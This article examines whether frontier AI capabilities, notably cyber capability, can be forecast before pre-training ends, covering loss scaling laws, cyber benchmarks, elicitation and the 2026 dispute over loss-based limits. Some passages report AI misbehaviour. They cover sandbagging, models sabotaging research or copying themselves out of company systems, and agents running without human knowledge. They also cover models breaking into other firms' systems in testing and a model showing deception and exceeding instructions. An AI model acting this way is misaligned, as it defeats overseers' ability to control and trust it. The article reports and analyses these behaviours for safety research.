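# Whether a Frontier AI Model's Capabilities, Including Cyber Capability, Can Be Evaluated Before Its Pre-training Is Complete

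## How a frontier model is built and when it can be tested

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code. Pre-training can occupy thousands of chips for months, and the developer does not have the model it set out to make until this stage ends. Developers and governments want to know early what the model will be able to do. They worry in particular about cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in software and break into computer systems, because a model with enough of it is dangerous even if the developer never sells it.

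Researchers hold roughly three views on how much anyone can know about a model's capabilities before pre-training is complete. Some think that pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text from outside its training data, gives useful warning of new abilities. Others trust only tests on a trained model. A third group accepts that forecasts are uncertain but considers them good enough if the developer acts on them with a safety margin. The disagreement became public in late 2026. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits to development, based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, who holds the same post at Anthropic, replied on December 4 that training after pre-training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its loss, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's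 *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

### From trial runs to release

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many models at a fraction of the planned size to compare data mixtures, designs and settings. They fit scaling laws to the results, which are formulas that relate loss or task scores to model size, data quantity or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP). The company can test these small models as thoroughly as it likes, but they are weaker than the planned model, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about it.

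Developers also decide at this point which planned runs deserve close attention. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practice among the large developers in the forum, describes how they choose. A developer may set a level of training compute below which a model skips the dangerous-capability tests, with exceptions for specialized models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Above that level, research and assessment teams consider whether the model will lead the company's product line, which design or algorithmic improvements might multiply the effect of the compute, and which kinds of input and output the model will handle.

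Developers then start the main pre-training run. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. At intervals, engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and measure its loss on held-out text. They can therefore test a checkpoint soon after the run starts, but the model is still unfinished and keeps changing.

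Pre-training produces the base model. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its post-training team at the time, described it in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, as a model that imitates the whole content of the web and can take on any number of personas. It won't necessarily answer a question, and may well produce a list of further questions instead, because web pages often contain such lists.

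Post-training is everything done to the base model after pre-training. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Schulman described post-training as narrowing the model to one persona, a helpful assistant. Developers have since begun using RL on a large scale to train models to write code, solve scientific problems and work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Pachocki still describes post-training as eliciting capabilities that are latent in the base model, although he grants that the line between the phases can blur. If post-training mostly elicits existing capabilities, measurements taken during pre-training address the capabilities that matter in the finished model. If it also adds new ones, even precise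 measurements taken during pre-training will miss them.

A finished model goes through other stages before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The internal stage can be long, and outsiders may know little about it. In spring 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had a model called Mythos, which was larger than any it sold and which the company believed was a step change in cyber capability. According to thezvi's *AI #162*, Anthropic was keeping the model in-house until it was ready.

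### Four moments of testing

An evaluation measures an existing model, whereas a forecast estimates how a model that does not yet exist would score. The two are easy to confuse because a developer who tests a checkpoint usually wants to know about the finished model, and so uses the checkpoint's score to forecast how that model will perform.

Before the run starts, developers can only forecast the model's capabilities, using the scores of earlier models, the results of the trial runs, and the plan for compute and data. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a team expecting a large advance may work through possible threats beforehand, which can lead to extra safeguards, closer monitoring of the run, or changes to the training data.

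During the run, the developer can evaluate checkpoints and extrapolate from them to the finished model. Loss is the easiest thing to measure. The forum notes that developers can track it on scientific or technical text, where it provides a continuous measure before ordinary benchmarks work. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, are harder to use early in training. A checkpoint that cannot yet follow instructions or operate a command line will score near zero on a hacking task, and that score is compatible with almost any later result. The forum therefore warns that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Some developers have tried to get around this by using tasks of graduated difficulty and giving partial credit for each step. Others have begun to build dashboards that show such indicators in real time, so that an unexpected jump can trigger fuller tests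 and tighter security for the rest of the run. As of that report, however, nobody could reliably predict how a given benchmark gain would translate into real-world ability.

Outsiders have sometimes had access to unfinished models too. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers access to snapshots from different stages of training over several months, as it reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It did not say there whether any of the snapshots came from before the end of pre-training. Any that did would have been of little use to testers who probe a model by talking to it.

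When pre-training ends, the base model is complete and its final loss is known. Testers can evaluate the model by prompting it with a few worked examples or by briefly fine-tuning it to follow instructions. These tests measure the base model's capabilities directly, but they can only help forecast those of the post-trained model. That forecast is less uncertain than earlier ones because the outcome of pre-training, a large unknown, no longer has to be predicted.

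Proper evaluation becomes possible after post-training, and it takes time. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three methods. A relative assessment compares the new model with older ones on benchmarks and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a specific skill that would-be attackers lack, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack from end to end, and costs so much that the forum doubts it is feasible for every model. Uncertainty remains even then, because evaluators still have to infer from the test results what would happen in the real world.

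That last step matters because companies and laws usually describe their capability thresholds in words. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* summarizes OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber as the ability to find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software without human help, or to carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. No single score corresponds to that threshold. Anyone who wants to say before training whether a model will cross it has to forecast the model's scores and then judge what those scores would mean, and either step can go wrong.

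Nobody in the dispute claims they can measure the finished model before pre-training ends. The participants disagree about how good the substitutes are (loss, trial models, checkpoints, the record of past models) and how much error a decision can tolerate. A forecast with a wide margin of error may be good enough for deciding to improve a data center's security this year, but useless as proof that next year's model will be harmless.

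### How testers measure cyber capability

The oldest kind of test in common use is the capture-the-flag exercise, borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The organizers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and anyone who breaks in can read it. Grading is automatic and cheap, so a developer can run hundreds of these exercises on every new model. But the puzzles are small and self-contained, and each is designed to have a solution. Written solutions to many of them are also on the internet, so they may be in the training data.

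Exploit-writing benchmarks require the model to produce an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a software flaw. This is closer to what an attacker needs, and the test is hard to pass with fluent text alone because the exploit either runs or fails. Models can quickly reach the maximum score on such benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, so this benchmark can no longer show whether a successor is better, and a forecaster can't extend a trend based on it alone. On ExploitGym, which is harder, Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for the model, against 30.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

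A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack of many steps, such as getting a foothold on one machine, stealing passwords, moving to other machines and reaching the target. Ranges test the planning and persistence that single puzzles leave out, although a range without active defenders is easier to attack than a guarded network. Scores can jump sharply even when the model's reliability at each step improves moderately and steadily. If an attack takes ten steps and the model must succeed at all of them, an 80% chance of success at each step gives it about an 11% chance of completing the attack (0.8 to the tenth power), while a 95% chance at each step gives it about a 60% chance. This is one reason testers count the steps completed as well as the attacks finished.

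The time horizon puts tasks of different kinds on one scale. Testers record how long human experts need for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate. A common form is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for a task, P is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. Forecasters like the measure because it has no fixed ceiling, but it requires enough long tasks with recorded human times, which are expensive to collect.

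### What elicitation does to a score

All of these scores depend on elicitation as well as on the model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, and it can change a result greatly. If a model writes a working exploit on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt records 10%. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, if the attempts are independent. They rarely are fully independent, because a model that misreads a target is likely to misread it every time. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, so the success rate over several attempts is often the relevant figure for cyber capability.

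Tools affect a model's score as much as repeated attempts do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools built next year, even if its weights haven't changed. A low score may also reflect refusal rather than inability, which is why OpenAI measured Astra's exploit scores with its safeguards off. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies commonly promise in their safety policies to account for these problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation of a model's capabilities among the features these policies share, along with evaluation at set times, such as during training, before deployment and after deployment.

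Forecasts based on earlier models' scores also depend on how well testers elicited those models' capabilities. If the elicitation was poor, the trend will be too low. A forecaster must also make assumptions about the tools and budgets that people will use with a successor model, perhaps a year after the forecast.

### Why the timing matters

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a frontier model just before release is not early enough. It criticized the company policies of the time, which centered on such tests. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, METR reasoned, whereas the danger from a car or a toy falls mainly on the customer. Thieves may copy the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended,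 sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. METR thought the model could do this even during training. It added that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end the risk from public access by switching that access off, but the weights can be stolen as long as they exist, even if no one ever uses them.

METR called pre-deployment testing necessary but insufficient. It also asked for dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use at the latest, for better forecasts before training, and for developers to secure their models' weights before building stronger ones.

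Some of these dangers require earlier warning than others. Testing after post-training but before employees get access is early enough to guard against internal misuse. A model acting on its own during training is mainly a concern in RL, when it has tools and tasks, and by then the base model can be tested. Guarding against theft requires knowing the model's capabilities before pre-training ends, because strong security takes a long time to build and later checkpoints may already be worth stealing. Developers also need to estimate those capabilities before pre-training begins to decide whether to start the run at all.

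Practice has since moved considerably toward METR's position. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a critical threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. Events in 2026 showed that the concern was real. By August, Reuters reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity testing. The same month, OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside evaluators also now get access earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google,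 Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents working inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge.

In September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for monitoring capabilities, including cyber risks, during both training and deployment. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Nearly all of this concerns models that already exist, at least as checkpoints. The better forecasts that METR asked for have been slower to become routine.

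A developer's financial reason to keep a model, even when caution favors stopping, grows during training. Canceling a run before it begins means giving up only a plan, but canceling near the end wastes most of the compute budget. The evidence about the model also gets much better during training, so it is strongest when the developer has the most reason to keep the model. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model in the same series, after internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed its instructions, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still planned to keep the base model and put it through further RL for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

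## The view that pre-training loss gives advance warning

The best evidence about a model comes late in training, so developers want an earlier signal. Pre-training loss is the main candidate because engineers can forecast it before the run starts. People who rely on it also think that a model with lower loss is more capable in general, including in ways nobody has thought to test. There is good evidence that loss is predictable, but the link between loss and general ability rests on a historical pattern, and most of the argument is about how far to trust that pattern.

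### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of N tokens,

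L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that really appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the next, and so on. Researchers call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Suppose the three tokens of a very short text get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity in the strict sense is e raised to that power, about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

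Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, prefers to call a pre-trained model a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent in information theory. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. The link to intelligence is less obvious. A model can predict a closing bracket in a program if it has learned only the language's grammar, but to predict the number a function will return, it must have learned something about what the function does. Once a model has learned the easy regularities in its data, any further fall in loss has to come from learning harder ones, and on this view that is much of what people mean by understanding.

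Loss on a fixed text also remains useful from one model generation to the next, while benchmarks go out of date. Pachocki points out that most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and that models had largely exhausted the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4. Loss also changes gradually, with small improvements in the model producing small changes in it.

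### Forecasting loss before the run

The scaling law that developers use for this has a simple form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is training compute, and L(C) is the loss that a model trained with that much compute should reach. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses because text is partly random. For example, even a perfect predictor couldn't always predict which of several sensible names a programmer will give to a variable. In practice, a fitted E also includes loss from whatever this kind of model cannot learn from this kind of data, so it doesn't measure only the randomness in the text.

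The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. If C is measured in multiples of a reference run's compute, A is the reducible loss of that run. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), so it shrinks faster when α is larger. The formula describes one recipe, with the same architecture, data mixture and training method. If researchers find a better recipe, the constants may change, and they have to run new trials.

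As an example with invented numbers, suppose the floor E is 0.60, the reducible loss at the reference compute is 0.40, and α is 0.05. The reference model's loss is then 1.00. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.891, reducing it to 0.357 and the total loss to 0.957. The total loss is 0.918 at 100 times the compute and 0.883 at 1,000 times. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.043 and the third by about 0.035, although the third requires 100 times as much additional compute.

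Suppose a forecaster has only the first two runs, with losses of 1.00 and 0.957, and has to guess the floor. Any floor below 0.957 fits both points exactly with the right α, which is about 0.019 for a floor of zero and about 0.107 for a floor of 0.80. The table compares the forecasts from these wrong floors with the true curve, again using invented numbers.

| Compute (reference = 1) | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.60 (true) | Floor of 0.80 |
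|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.896 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.846 |

The forecasts stay close for a while, so a wrong floor causes little error over a short extrapolation. It causes much more error when estimating the compute needed to reach a given loss. On the true curve, reaching a loss of 0.85 takes about 12,000 times the reference compute, but the estimate is about 4,500 times with a floor of zero and about 450,000 times with a floor of 0.80. More trial runs help, especially if they cover a wide range of compute, but the curves separate so slowly at first that a little measurement noise can make it hard to tell which one is right.

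OpenAI had an early success with this method. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a scaling law of this form, including the floor, to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without looking at any partial results, and it came very close to GPT-4's final loss on internal code that the company had kept out of the training data. However, this was a single run, and OpenAI chose to publish the forecast after it had worked. The forecast was also of loss, which is easier to predict than scores on tasks.

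OpenAI seems to have continued to favor its internal code as test text. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote an OpenAI speaker who calls this code the best held-out data they have and jokes that a model *is* its loss on the monorepo, the repository that holds the company's code. The notes also quote a description of the GPT approach as resting on two facts, that developers can predict test loss and that lower test loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. Few people dispute that developers can predict loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, grants that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he opposes relying on it alone to set limits.

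### The losses OpenAI published

The main public evidence for a link between loss and intelligence is the series Pachocki released in November 2026. It covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, and uses what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. Developers usually keep such figures private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors judge where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it.

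The series starts with GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99. It could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the original ChatGPT. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI then trained later models specifically to reason this way. The report by IT之家 gives losses of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8.

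Pachocki gives the most detail about mathematics. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year to evaluate them. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to arrive, one after another in a single thread of messages. He found it surreal to see questions he and his colleagues had long thought about answered this way. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 looks less dramatic, since it raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^−L) from about 37% to about 47%.

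The series omits GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability. Pachocki instead describes in words how they fit the pattern. GPT-2 set a new record for perplexity on older datasets and was arguably the first model to consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Loss has fallen unevenly. thezvi observed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och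 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and saw no matching break in two indices of benchmark scores.

Changes in OpenAI's research and compute supply explain some of the unevenness. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw reads the sudden drop as the delayed result of this period. In this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pre-training, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. OpenAI's Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research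 and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

On this reading, the flat years are consistent with the scaling law, which predicts lower loss only when a developer uses more compute or improves its methods. But the published series doesn't test the law, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, outsiders can't separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods, or fit the curve they would need to forecast the next model's loss. They can only extend the trend in time, which is a poor substitute because the forecast depends so heavily on the rate they choose. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the 2026 rate, but almost three years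 at the earlier one.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a pre-training loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where they typically give the correct token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what the abilities will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of alignment auditing, which look for harmful goals or behavior in a model, to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing when someone is testing or training them.

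He worries most that AI may speed up pre-training research itself. Researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If models can find such ideas the way they found proofs, he thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts this work would progress fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. His colleague Boaz Barak gave a shorter version of the argument, which thezvi quotes. Clever ideas lower the pre-training loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Barak thinks it unwise to rush through this cycle until the models exceed what people can monitor and control.

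Pachocki proposes that frontier developers agree on how to evaluate models at this level, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses the models. He also wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

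Developers can forecast loss, so a limit on loss, unlike one on benchmark scores, lets them work out beforehand whether a planned run is likely to exceed it. They can then make the run smaller, or stop early if the checkpoints improve faster than expected. A limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms, which a cap on compute would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, arguing that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

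Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, also supported it. He reported that Microsoft had run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819. He said this was in the same range as the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

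### How far the numbers can carry the argument

Microsoft's case was unusually easy. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. If a model's total loss on a file is 800 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.80. If another tokenizer cuts the file into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token is 0.89, although the model predicts the file equally well. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which removes this effect by dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes.

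The problem may even affect OpenAI's own series. thezvi passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally produces fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, the flat part of the graph could obscure some real progress.

Pachocki concedes that laboratories also differ in their training data and test texts, but he thinks they can find ways to compare base models if they commit to transparency. thezvi would accept each company publishing its own trend as a first step. Anthropic did so on December 4. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. The two companies' curves come from different test texts, so comparing them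 doesn't show which company has the better base model.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts it, but reports that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small. A small test set matters more when the differences in loss are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 and that the set holds 100,000 independent tokens. The standard error of the average is then 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. That is much larger than the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but much smaller than the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Real tokens are not independent, which makes the error larger, but scoring every model on the same text makes the differences between models more reliable. A bigger sample would not correct a bias in the choice of text. Code from a single company may favor models that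 happen to have learned its programming style.

The unknown floor is harder to deal with, since nobody knows how much of the code is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small improvement in perplexity brings a larger increase in intelligence. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, but 13% if it were 0.30. Developers who agree on a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know how large an increase in capability they were allowing.

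Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. OpenAI matched losses to abilities after the fact, using a handful of models that were also improving in many other ways over the same years. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but does not think it proves that the lower loss caused them.

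The pattern still deserves some weight, because large falls in loss since GPT-2 have repeatedly come with abilities that earlier models lacked. A developer that forecasts a loss of 0.69 for its next model has good reason to expect more new abilities, and it can tighten security and prepare a wide range of tests before the run begins. But it can't tell from the forecast whether those abilities will include breaking into a well-defended network, or how dangerous they will be. A forecast of unchanged loss would also give little assurance that abilities will stay the same. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increased what models can do without reducing their perplexity, and Kaplan bases his reply on gains of that kind.

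## The view that only a trained model can be tested

PYMNTS notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. Some researchers think this is hard to avoid, because so much of a modern model's ability comes from post-training. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's proposal makes the most detailed public case for this view, using figures Anthropic had not released before. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and would keep it as an early warning. But he thinks evaluators have to test the finished model to know how capable it is.

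### The capability index behind the comparison

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan needed a single measure of ability that applies across several generations of models. He used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks.

Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form, each model has an ability θ, each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

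s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Not every model has to take every test, because models from the years between can connect a 2023 model to a 2026 model even if those two have no informative benchmark in common. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic puts its internal benchmarks on the same scale as public ones.

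The points have no natural unit, but an invented example shows what they could mean. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index score of 127 would get 21% of the tasks right, one at 137 would get 43%, and one at 149 would get 71%. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as noisy, a gap of two or three points means little. And because the index averages over many skills, two models with the same score may differ considerably in hacking ability.

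### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses of seven older models with their AECI scores. The Claude losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

| Developer | Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
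| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. If developers had agreed on a loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with the more capable o3.

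Only the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 is small enough to be noise. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This makes comparisons between the companies unreliable, but it matters less for comparisons between models from the same company, which are the ones Kaplan needs.

Some of the difference comes from how the models work during a test. o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, but a base model cannot do this when engineers measure its loss. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Techkoll reports that METR's note offers this as a possible reason why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while the benchmark indices did not. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. thezvi reads OpenAI's flat years in a similar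 way, attributing the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A measure of pre-training alone, thezvi argues, misses "at least half the picture".

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In the OpenAI figures, the weakest model with a loss of about 0.90 scored 127, and the one model at 0.876 scored 137, so the minimum seems to rise as loss falls. The maximum, however, depends on what the developer does next. Setting a safety limit requires knowing the maximum, because the limit is meant to rule out dangerous abilities.

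### The argument premise by premise

Kaplan's table supports part of the case for waiting, but the full case needs more. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The abilities that matter for safety are those a model has after post-training.
2. A base model's loss is fixed when pre-training ends, whatever happens afterwards.
3. Post-training adds a lot of ability, and adds more to some models than to others.
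4. So models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability, and loss alone cannot show what a finished model will be able to do.
5. Nothing else that a developer knows before pre-training ends can fill the gap.
6. So a useful measurement has to wait for a trained model.

The argument is sound as far as the fourth step. Even someone who steals a base model will probably post-train it before using it, so the post-trained abilities are the ones to worry about. The table supports the claim about post-training well, particularly if the three Sonnet models share a base model, as their identical losses suggest. In that case, pre-training can't explain the difference in their scores.

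But an insufficient measure can still be very informative. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Anthropic's newer figures also suggest that models with lower loss score higher. Kaplan also published the losses and scores of three internal models, and 机器之心 lists these by month alongside the released models.

| Month (2026) | Released model | Loss | AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI |
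|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In each month the internal model had the lower loss and the higher score, so loss alone would have ranked each pair correctly, although the August difference in scores is tiny. The internal models may also have had newer post-training, so lower loss may not fully explain their higher scores. Loss seems to predict scores fairly well when a company's post-training is changing slowly, but badly when the company has just found a much better method.

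The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which Kaplan's comparison doesn't test. He shows that a forecaster who knew only o3's loss would have badly misjudged the model. But OpenAI also knew that it intended to apply RL, roughly how much compute it would use for this, and how earlier models had responded. A table of losses and scores can't show whether all this would have been enough for a good forecast.

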